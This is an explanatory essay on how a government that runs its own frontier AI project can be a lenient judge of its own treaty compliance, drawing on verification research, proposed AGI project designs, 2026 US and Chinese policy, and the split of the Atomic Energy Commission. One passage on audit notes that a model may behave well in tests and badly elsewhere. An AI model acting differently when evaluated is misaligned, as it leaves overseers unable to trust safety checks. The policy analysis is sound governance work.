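# When a government builds frontier AI and judges its own treaty compliance

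## Why a state that builds AI is a doubtful judge of its own compliance

A national AGI project is a programme in which a government owns, runs or directs the development of its country's most capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Frontier AI is a broader term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit frontier AI. A government that signed one while running its own project would be in an awkward position, because it would both build the systems and tell other states whether it was complying. Such a statement is self-certification when nobody outside the government checks it.

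As far as public research up to late November 2026 shows, no major powers have a binding treaty that limits their development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in 2024, legally binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap development. For such caps, there are only proposals and new institutions. States have a longer record of judging themselves in nuclear power, nuclear weapons and arms control.

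*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting only itself could put it at a strategic disadvantage. This creates interest in verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. The paper assumes that governments play a major part in AI development and that a cheating state may spend billions of dollars on hiding a breach. Under those conditions, outsiders cannot tell an honest government's assurance from a dishonest one's.

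### One government, four roles

A government can have four roles in relation to an AI system. As a developer, it pays for the chips and staff, sets the schedule and wants the system to work. As a customer, it uses the system in its armed forces, intelligence agencies or tax office, and wants it soon. As a safety regulator, it protects the public from accidents and misuse. As a party to a treaty, it must tell other governments what is happening inside its borders.

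If private companies develop the AI, the government holds only the last three roles and can be strict at fairly little cost to itself, because the companies pay for any delay. A national AGI project puts all four roles under one head of government. The government can still give the regulating role to an independent regulator, a public body with its own legal powers, appointments and budget, outside the chain of command of those it regulates. Without one, the project is likely to become self-regulating, meaning that the body that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. The treaty role is harder to hand over, because other states hold the government itself responsible for keeping its promise, whichever office checks compliance.

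### An invented agreement

No real treaty between rival powers caps frontier AI, so the example here is invented. Two rival states, Country A and Country B, agree on three things. Neither will carry out a training run (the computation that produces an AI model from data) of more than 10^27 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Each will notify the other of large runs below that cap, and each will test its models before deploying them. Country A has a national AGI project.

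Others have proposed similar caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them, four of which set a hard ceiling on training: two at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Both of the 10^27 proposals also require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so that would be a natural threshold for the duty to notify.

### Six steps, and what leniency buys at each

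To judge whether Country A is keeping this agreement, someone has to interpret the rules, declare the country's activities, inspect those activities, certify the result, answer any challenge to the certificate from Country B, and correct any breach. Any institution that does part of this work is a compliance body. If the people who run the project also control the compliance bodies, they benefit from being lenient at every step.

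Interpretation, one of the six, can matter a great deal. Suppose the project trains a base model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then spends another 3 × 10^26 on post-training, which makes the model useful for particular work. Together they total 1.2 × 10^27, which is over the cap, but each is legal if counted as a separate run. The invented agreement does not specify which count is right, so a government lawyer who chooses to count them separately gives the project a third more computation without lying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, deals with this by setting a separate limit for post-training. Distributed training, in which data centres far apart work as one, raises a similar question about what counts as a single run.

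A government's declaration can be accurate about every site it lists and still omit one. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared computing did what its owner claims from checking that there is no undeclared computing. Even a government that isn't cheating has a reason to omit a secret site, because a rival's spies could use the declaration to find it. The amount of computing omitted may be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that figure as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one network, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an assumed round number),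 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

Country A's inspectors need passes, clearances and escorts, and in a national project the developers can influence all three. Light inspection benefits the developers because it means fewer interruptions, fewer people who know the project's secrets, and no written record of awkward findings. Baker and colleagues examine some methods that depend less on goodwill, such as security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and power sensors, but many of these still need development and testing. Whistleblower programmes are closer to ready. Baker and colleagues note that the usefulness of these programmes depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are, and a secret state project presumably picks its staff for loyalty. They leave open which organisations should do the checking.

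An official then has to sign the certificate. For the third promise in the invented agreement, it would state that the tests took place and, presumably, that the results were acceptable. Existing tests of AI risk are limited, so borderline results are likely, and the official who has to judge them may also be dealing with a defence ministry that has waited a year for the model. If the official interprets the results generously, the ministry gets the model now. Refusing to sign would delay the model, and Country B may well take the refusal as an admission.

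Suppose Country B complains that satellite images show the cooling plant of an AI data centre at a site Country A never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect such sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 high-end chips, if nobody is hiding them. If a private company owned the building, Country A's government could investigate and report back with some independence. When the government owns it, the government is answering an accusation against itself, and a vague reply protects its secrets and delays further scrutiny. Such a reply could also count against Country A if the treaty was drafted carefully. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

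A government that judges its own compliance has the clearest incentive to be lenient when it has to correct a violation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a training run above the limit must halt it, report it to a treaty body, and resume only with that body's approval. The body can also order a pause, not just recommend one, if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. A government that obeyed these rules while building its own AI would have to report itself, idle its own chips and give its rival proof of a breach. If it instead let the run finish and promised to do better, it would still have the model.

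Officials can collect most of these gains while believing that they are acting honestly. The larger temptation is to cheat deliberately. Scher and Thiergart describe a mismatch in which the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it while the catastrophic risks spread across humanity, so a state that thinks the risks are fairly low may decide to race ahead. Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will target the check least likely to detect it. The six steps seem to be open to the same tactic, since five strict ones do not make up for a sixth that the project controls.

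### What happens when governments regulate governments

There is some evidence for this doubt from domestic regulation. In their 1977 essay, *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote that public policy increasingly requires one government agency to change the behaviour of another. They thought this was harder than regulating private firms. Koppell (1998) summarises their reasons in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*. A regulator often cannot cut off another agency's funds and has no say over its budget or staff. The agency can also find allies elsewhere in government and cite competing goals, as when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cited its goal of cheap electricity when faced with pollution control.

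Koppell was not convinced by Wilson and Rachal, because they had drawn their examples of failure only from public bodies, and private ones might be just as hard to regulate. He compared existing case studies and found no dramatic difference between the regulation of public and private bodies, apart from a distinct culture and a different level of involvement by the courts. His pilot study had few cases and, by his own account, subjective coding, and it compared the form of regulation but not how well it worked.

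*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015), a later and much larger study, compared thousands of public and private American power plants, hospitals and water utilities that provide similar services under the same environmental laws. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and about 20 per cent more likely to be serious violators. When they broke the air rules, regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine them than to fine private violators. Public water utilities had about 14 per cent more health violations than private ones and 29 per cent more monitoring violations, which are failures to sample, analyse or report properly.

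Konisky and Teodoro's explanation fits a national AGI project rather well. A public manager must secure money for compliance through politics, while a firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. A fine on a public body punishes the public that the regulator serves. The ultimate threat, closure, is often empty, and they remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. It is hard to imagine a regulator closing a project that the head of government considers vital to national survival.

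The gaps in Clean Air Act compliance are large relative to the average but amount to only about one percentage point, and they lost statistical significance when Konisky and Teodoro widened the sample to all types of major facility. Two of their three results on enforcement were also not statistically significant. Most of the public bodies were local, and their regulators were federal and state agencies outside the local chain of command. A regulator that answered to the same leader as the project it oversaw would probably find enforcement harder, but the study cannot show that.

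### Safety at home and reassurance abroad

Clean air law is also safety regulation, meant to protect the public at home. Treaty compliance, by contrast, has to reassure a foreign government, possibly a hostile one, that has no vote in Country A and will suspect it sees only what Country A wants it to see.

Public safety and treaty compliance can diverge. If Country A's project carries out a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP at a well-guarded site, tests the model with great care and releases it to nobody, a domestic safety regulator might be satisfied, but Country B would still be the victim of a breach. If Country A instead notifies a run of 10^26 FLOP as required, and poor security then lets someone steal the model before it is deployed, that could be a disaster for public safety without breaking any of the three promises. Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to showing compliance than to protecting the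 public, because an inspector with a security clearance can protect the public without publishing anything, while a rival state gets little comfort from reports it isn't allowed to read.

Most of the relevant nuclear history, including the 1974 decision to divide the US Atomic Energy Commission, concerns safety regulation. It is good evidence on whether officials go easy on projects that their own organisation runs, and on which kinds of separation help. Using it to show that a rival would believe a treaty certificate requires a further argument, because it is not direct evidence of that. The AI literature does not yet supply that evidence either. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

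### The case for a single authority

One serious counterargument is that a government may find it easier to keep a promise about its own project than about several private companies. To hold companies to the cap, it must pass laws, license, inspect and perhaps go to court against firms that face competition and can hire lawyers. Its levers over private bodies are also weaker than they look. Koppell points out that withholding public money from a hospital is blunt, self-defeating and politically improbable. In a national project, one authority can order a halt and controls the budget, buildings and staff. Country B would also know who was responsible if the cap were broken.

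Scher and Thiergart partly support this. They expect that concentrating a country's AI chips in fewer places would make verification easier, because fewer facilities would need monitoring and security. But they say that who owns or uses the chips matters much less than where they are, so a government could gather privately owned chips into a few monitored sites without taking over the research. The environmental findings do not settle the question of ownership either. In Indiana University's announcement of the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions and noted that privatisation brings its own problems, including a loss of accountability.

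The strength of this argument depends on what Country B fears. If it fears that a company will break the cap without the government's knowledge, a national project ought to help, since the government has fewer independent actors to control. If it fears that Country A's leaders will break the cap on purpose, the single chain of command makes things worse. Leaders could use it to order a halt or to order that work continue in secret, and fewer people outside it would be in a position to notice.

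## Plans for a government AGI project and who would check it

Bostrom (2025) noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government was publicly known to be running a frontier AGI effort in mid-2025. Researchers and officials have nevertheless proposed several ways to organise one. Their plans differ a good deal in who would own the project, who could inspect it and who would be accountable for it to other countries.

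### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea in its annual report. It called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this was the top recommendation of 32, and the stated aim was "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

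The government might not have owned much of the proposed "Manhattan Project" for AI, despite the name. A forum discussion, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), quotes the Commission's request for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Those companies would have done the work, and the Pentagon would have ensured it got priority. The recommendation named no inspector and did not discuss what the United States would tell other governments. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist objected that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

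The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

Later writers say more about oversight. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs checks for a project run by the US government. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a project with many member states, which its author calls a work in progress. Bostrom would leave AGI to companies with shareholders around the world.

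| Plan | Who owns or controls it | Who checks it | Who answers to foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Companies under government contract | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | US government | A board with powers from Congress, plus internal teams | The president and foreign-policy officials |
| Belfield | US, allies and companies, with Washington deciding | Possibly an international AI agency | The partnership, by sharing information and perhaps admitting inspectors |
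| Forethought | Member states and investors, with 52% for the US | Member states, by voting and by holding kill switches | The international organisation |
| Bostrom | Shareholders in many countries | The host government | The host government, and the company to its foreign shareholders |

### Audit, risk monitoring and verification in a US project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. The paper is about how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and draws partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

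Its most powerful safeguard is a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give the Board legal authority to approve or refuse both the training of a large model at a new level of computing power and particular uses of a finished model inside the project. Technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and get the agreement of a supermajority of the Board, before the main training run, before post-training, before internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, and the president could order an immediate halt, but the Board would make the final decision on whether a run stopped over safety could resume.

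The internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Auditors are used to checking compliance. Judging whether the rules work is harder, because a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so staff could follow every procedure and still miss the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the government's ordinary auditors, such as the inspectors general in each department, have the technical knowledge to do this. One option in the paper is a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. The law that normally governs inspectors general lets them see agency records, subpoena information and take complaints from whistleblowers.

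A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate how likely the project was to cause a catastrophe. At each checkpoint it would put a rough probability on each possible bad outcome of going ahead, such as losing control of the model, and try to forecast the risk several steps in advance. It would not choose the safety research or decide whether to train a model. The US National Research Council discussed this division in a 1983 report on federal risk assessment. The Council wanted officials to keep the facts about a risk distinct from judgements about whether to accept it, but did not recommend giving the two jobs to different staff because it feared they would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway, because competition with a rival state could distort the estimates, and would have the teams share information often, for instance at weekly meetings. Hastings-Woodhouse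 concedes that nobody has a well-established method for making such estimates.

The designated verification project would develop tools for checking whether states kept a future agreement to restrict AI. It could be based at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and Sandia is a candidate because it already works on remote sensing and verification. The project's staff would need less stringent security clearances than the people building AGI, which would make it easier for them to work with other countries. A precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams worked together to test ways of measuring nuclear explosions.

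Of these bodies, the verification project is the only one that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests placing "outside" the core project. That would put it beyond the reach of the project's managers, though a national laboratory still works for the Energy Secretary, who works for the president. It would also build tools rather than certify anything. The audit and risk-monitoring teams are, in the paper's words, functions "within the project". A special inspector general would be more independent than an ordinary team, but not completely, since presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

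The Board's independence is less clear. The paper proposes that the president nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, as with two nuclear safety bodies. Powers set by Congress would keep a project manager from overruling it. But the paper also counts the Board as part of the project's leadership, alongside executive branch officials. A board that has approved each stage of a model's development may find it awkward to report later that one of those stages broke a treaty.

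None of these bodies would be responsible for telling a foreign government that the United States was keeping its commitments. The Board could stop work, but the paper leaves negotiation to the wider policy establishment and to a division that tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants that division kept strictly separate from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Under the plan, if the United States paused because of a catastrophic risk, it would tell China and ideally supply verifiable evidence.

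### Sharing the project with other countries

Belfield proposes four institutions that support one another. Countries would regulate their own frontier AI companies, and an international AI agency would set and monitor common standards. Only countries whose regulatory systems the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies would run a joint project with private companies, and that project might eventually carry out most or all of the largest training runs.

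The agency could inspect companies and data centres itself. Belfield contrasts this with a proposal for an organisation that would mainly certify whole jurisdictions, though he sees the difference as one of degree. The difference matters a good deal when a state runs its own project, because an agency that certifies a jurisdiction has to judge whether the national regulator is doing its job, and a weak regulator makes the certificate less reliable. Inspectors in the data centre depend less on the regulator, though they still need the host to give them access.

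Building AGI jointly with allies might also make cheating harder. A joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing it would use, and Belfield argues that it could share some of that information with rivals. It could also share redacted risk assessments, or even admit inspectors. A country working alone could more easily hide that a run had begun. Belfield adds that investment would grow in steps, so a participant would struggle to conceal a second project of similar size.

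This would only partly reassure China. Belfield excludes rivals from the project itself because of the risk of espionage. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and he expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. Those partners could object or leave, but he says the East Asian ones depend on American military protection. An ally in that position might well keep quiet about a violation it noticed. The international agency would be a better witness, although Belfield expects it to grow out of a network of government AI institutes that includes the United States and many of its allies but did not include China when he wrote.

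The draft treaty in Forethought's note gives other countries more formal power. It would create a body modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The new body would contract private companies to build the AI. The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would need the new body's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP.

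Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Enforcement would need two-thirds of the votes. The other shareholders would hold at most 48 per cent together, so they could not enforce the treaty against the United States without its agreement.

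American control could become even stronger because companies may buy some of the last 23 per cent, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision alone. Under the summary of the plan, but not the draft treaty text, at least two-thirds of the founding members must also agree.

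Forethought's physical safeguards may therefore matter more than the votes. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the technology allowed it, decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. They would give allies real stop authority, meaning a legal power to halt an activity, but only over sites they know about.

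The plan recreates the conflict of interest at the international level for countries outside the organisation. The organisation would build the most advanced AI while deciding who else could train a large model. Its members would also vote on whether an outside country was in good standing, and a country that lost the vote would be shut out of all AI-related trade. If China stayed out, its main competitor in AI would have the largest share of the vote on whether China was complying.

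### Arguments against government ownership

Bostrom's alternative is to separate ownership from regulation. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would write the safety rules and could block a product or halt development until the company responsible met its standards. The government would promise not to nationalise the companies.

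Bostrom argues that a nationalised American project would give no ownership or influence to 95.8 per cent of the world's people. Foreign states could instead hold shares in a company developing AGI, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. They would get votes and profits, which might give them less reason to race. Those that hosted the company's data centres could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

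A large shareholding would give China a stake in the outcome, but not necessarily much information about what the company was doing. Bostrom notes that the United States already limits the voting rights and access to information of some foreign investors in its defence industry. It could apply the same limits to China, which would then know little about what was in the data centres.

The government might not stay neutral either. In the version with a single leading company, Bostrom lists ways for governments to help it win, including subsidies, tax breaks, obstacles for competitors and a waiver of antitrust law. A government that had backed a company this heavily would have almost as much reason to be lenient with it as if it owned the company. He also expects very fast progress to require an unusually close relationship between company and government, perhaps with officials working inside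 the company and, at the extreme, a public-private partnership.

Belfield opposes full nationalisation for more practical reasons. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, taking them for less would lead to a court fight, and the US government has had little experience of running anything like this for decades. He also worries that other states would see a purely national project as a threat and race in response, although he grants that such a project might be the most secure against spies.

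Hastings-Woodhouse does identify one clear advantage of a single government project. It could set one threshold at which all work must pause, without the risk that the least careful domestic company would pull ahead. A foreign competitor could still do so.

### How Washington combined the roles in late 2026

The US government already promotes, buys and tests frontier AI, and to a small extent develops it. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, states a policy of working with the private sector to promote both innovation and security, and of cultivating "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". It asks developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the final text asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in a draft.

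Outsiders have a limited view of how this works. The voluntary framework behind the reviews was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) supported safe innovation but insisted that the framework "must be public".

The Commerce Department's testing centre has a mixed mandate of its own. In June 2025 the department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an official statement, the Commerce Secretary told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for national-security risks, including cyber and biological ones, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests CAISI as an obvious source of experts for the AGI project's board, which makes sense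 on technical grounds. But a foreign government would know that CAISI had also been told to defend American companies abroad.

The Energy Department comes closest to being a developer. An executive order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, made the Energy Secretary responsible for a national effort to speed up science with AI. It includes a computing platform for training scientific models and building AI agents, and the order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission's stated goal isn't AGI, but if it grew into a national AGI project, the laboratories that Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind for verification would belong to the department building the AI.

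Congress has given a Pentagon committee two more jobs that Hastings-Woodhouse would separate. The 2026 defence act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*) creates the committee to look at advanced AI, including AGI. It must consider what money, staff and infrastructure the department needs for AI, and analyse the threat from adversaries' use of it. A frightening account of that threat would help justify a larger budget. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027.

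The federal government could also own part of the companies it regulates. In August 2025 it agreed to take just under 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and there has since been talk of stakes in AI companies. Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner with no seat on its board. Even a passive shareholder loses money when a regulator delays a product, so a stake could make the government less willing to regulate without giving it any say in how the company is run.

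On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred new name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary text with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models in training and in use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent external auditor would assess those controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

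These layers are similar to those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government project, and the external auditor goes further because it sits outside the organisation it examines. But the Accord gives the government no new power to stop a company, and Trump described it as "self-policing". The Accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with many of the same principles. The Accord's commitments apply to companies, so it would not by itself give a state-run project an outside auditor.

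The president announced a Super Intelligence Force five days later. Its task, according to dpa-AFX's *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026), is to coordinate the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement.

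An intelligence chief, a consumer regulator and a senior figure in military research thus share one body, whose stated purpose is to keep the country ahead. The same people are also supposed to describe the risks of doing so, an overlap that a separate risk-monitoring team is meant to avoid. The practical danger is limited for now. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force "has no statutory authority". It can coordinate agencies but has no legal power of its own to license or halt a training run. Existing regulators also remain active, and Crowell & Moring list the Federal Trade Commission among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

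The main rival design is the Department of AI proposed in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A department responsible only for AI could bring together expertise that is now scattered and take over safety work from agencies that buy or promote AI. But it would still be part of the executive branch, and the president could dismiss its secretary. If the government also ran a national AGI project, the department would need legal protection from White House interference to regulate independently, and it would be a much weaker check if the project were placed inside it. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of the current term in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

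### Promotion and regulation in China

China combines the roles more openly, though private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of its leading models. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and much of the rest of the government works towards it.

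Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, led the group, but it also included the ministries for science and for industry, whose job is to develop the technology they were regulating. The measures give equal weight to development and security. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

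The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This limit is sensible for a rule about online services, but it would be a serious gap for a treaty that caps training, because a laboratory could train a very large model for the state without falling under the measures.

China's closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in early 2025. Specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described it that year as a coalition of existing bodies that mainly represents China in international discussions. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build models as well as study their safety. That experience may make them better at testing, but an American negotiator would find it hard to accept them as independent.

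### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed on limits that anyone could check. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States called it a "super intelligence" dialogue, while China's statement called it an AI dialogue. A further meeting followed in Shenzhen on 19 November.

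An outsider can verify that officials met, and each government will know whether the other answered a call, but neither government can tell from the channel whether the other has reported every serious incident or described it honestly. If an American or Chinese state project had an accident, its own government would decide whether it counted as an incident, what to say about it and when.

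## The Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

For 28 years the United States developed and regulated nuclear technology through a single agency. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations, and decided whether those stations were safe enough to run. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

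### Three jobs for one commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member commission to run a nearly complete government monopoly on atomic energy. The commission's priorities were weapons, raw materials and secrecy. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, so there was no industry to regulate.

In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which let companies own reactors and made the growth of a nuclear industry an urgent national goal. The AEC now had to keep making weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls these tasks "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the NRC's official historian, so he was describing his employer's predecessor.

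The urgency came mostly from officials' fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would pull ahead, since forecasts of electricity demand did not call for reactors straight away. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". American utilities were less eager, because early reactors would cost far more than coal plants and might have a serious accident. The AEC offered them subsidised research and seven years of government-owned fuel without the usual charges. Because it was trying so hard to attract investors, the AEC had an obvious reason to keep its rules light. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation", which could kill the technology at birth.

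AEC officials cared about safety and knew that one bad accident could destroy the nuclear industry. In Walker's view, they considered development more urgent than safety, but not more important. Putting development first was easier because nobody could measure the risk of a new reactor precisely, and officials could more readily assume that scientists would eventually solve a safety problem than that a company would build a reactor.

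### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more plutonium than it consumes, and this one was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors engineers knew. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

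That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. Murray disclosed the experts' doubts at a hearing the next day. When Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the experts' report, the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

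The commissioners approved the construction permit on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. As Walker recounts, Commissioner Harold Vance admitted they would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but he feared waiting might delay "a very important program". Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

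The Joint Committee asked its staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people to a body that only regulated. The same difficulty could arise with AI, since many of the people who understand frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Congress made smaller reforms in 1957, requiring the AEC to publish the outside experts' reports on licence applications and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor, which it badly wanted.

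The Joint Committee itself wanted faster development. Representative Chet Holifield accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner" over the breeder, but he also sponsored a bill in 1956 to make the AEC build six pilot power plants. The same members of Congress were therefore pressing the AEC both to be more careful and to move faster.

### Separate offices under the same commissioners

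In 1961 the AEC tried to fix the problem internally. It took regulation away from the general manager, who ran the development programmes, and gave it to a Director of Regulation who reported to the commissioners. Two years later the two staffs moved to different locations. The audit and risk teams that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AGI project would be in much the same position.

The five commissioners still ran both regulation and development, and the development side was much bigger. In its report on the bill to divide the agency, the Senate Committee on Government Operations (*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, 1974) called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Regulation received $9 million in 1969, or 3.8 per cent of the AEC's combined spending on regulating and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 its share had risen to 14 per cent. The division had 1,400 of the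 agency's 7,439 staff.

Some work suffered even within the regulatory division. The committee cited an internal AEC study that found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. One reason was that protecting this material had a lower priority than reactor safety. Creating a separate regulatory office had not ensured that every danger got enough attention, although the AEC's own staff identified the failure.

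A court exposed another weakness in 1971. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions. Under the AEC's rules, its licensing boards did not have to examine those effects unless somebody raised them, and in some cases could not examine them until later. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland sued. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC itself had to weigh environmental harm at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. James Schlesinger, who became chairman shortly afterwards, decided not to appeal. He told the industry that the AEC's job was to serve the public interest and that companies would have to solve their own problems.

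Calvert Cliffs is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the breeder case, because agencies with no industry to promote also resisted the new environmental law, and the AEC had practical worries about electricity shortages. The ruling shows that an outside body could change the AEC's behaviour when the law gave citizens grounds to sue. Citizens might not be able to sue in a treaty dispute over a secret AI project.

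### What the agency's own experts said about emergency cooling

The dispute over emergency cooling showed the conflict more directly. A reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must get more water to the fuel before it overheats and perhaps melts. In small-scale tests at the AEC's Idaho site in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria, which limited how hot the metal around the fuel could get, among other things, and said that reactors meeting them would be safe.

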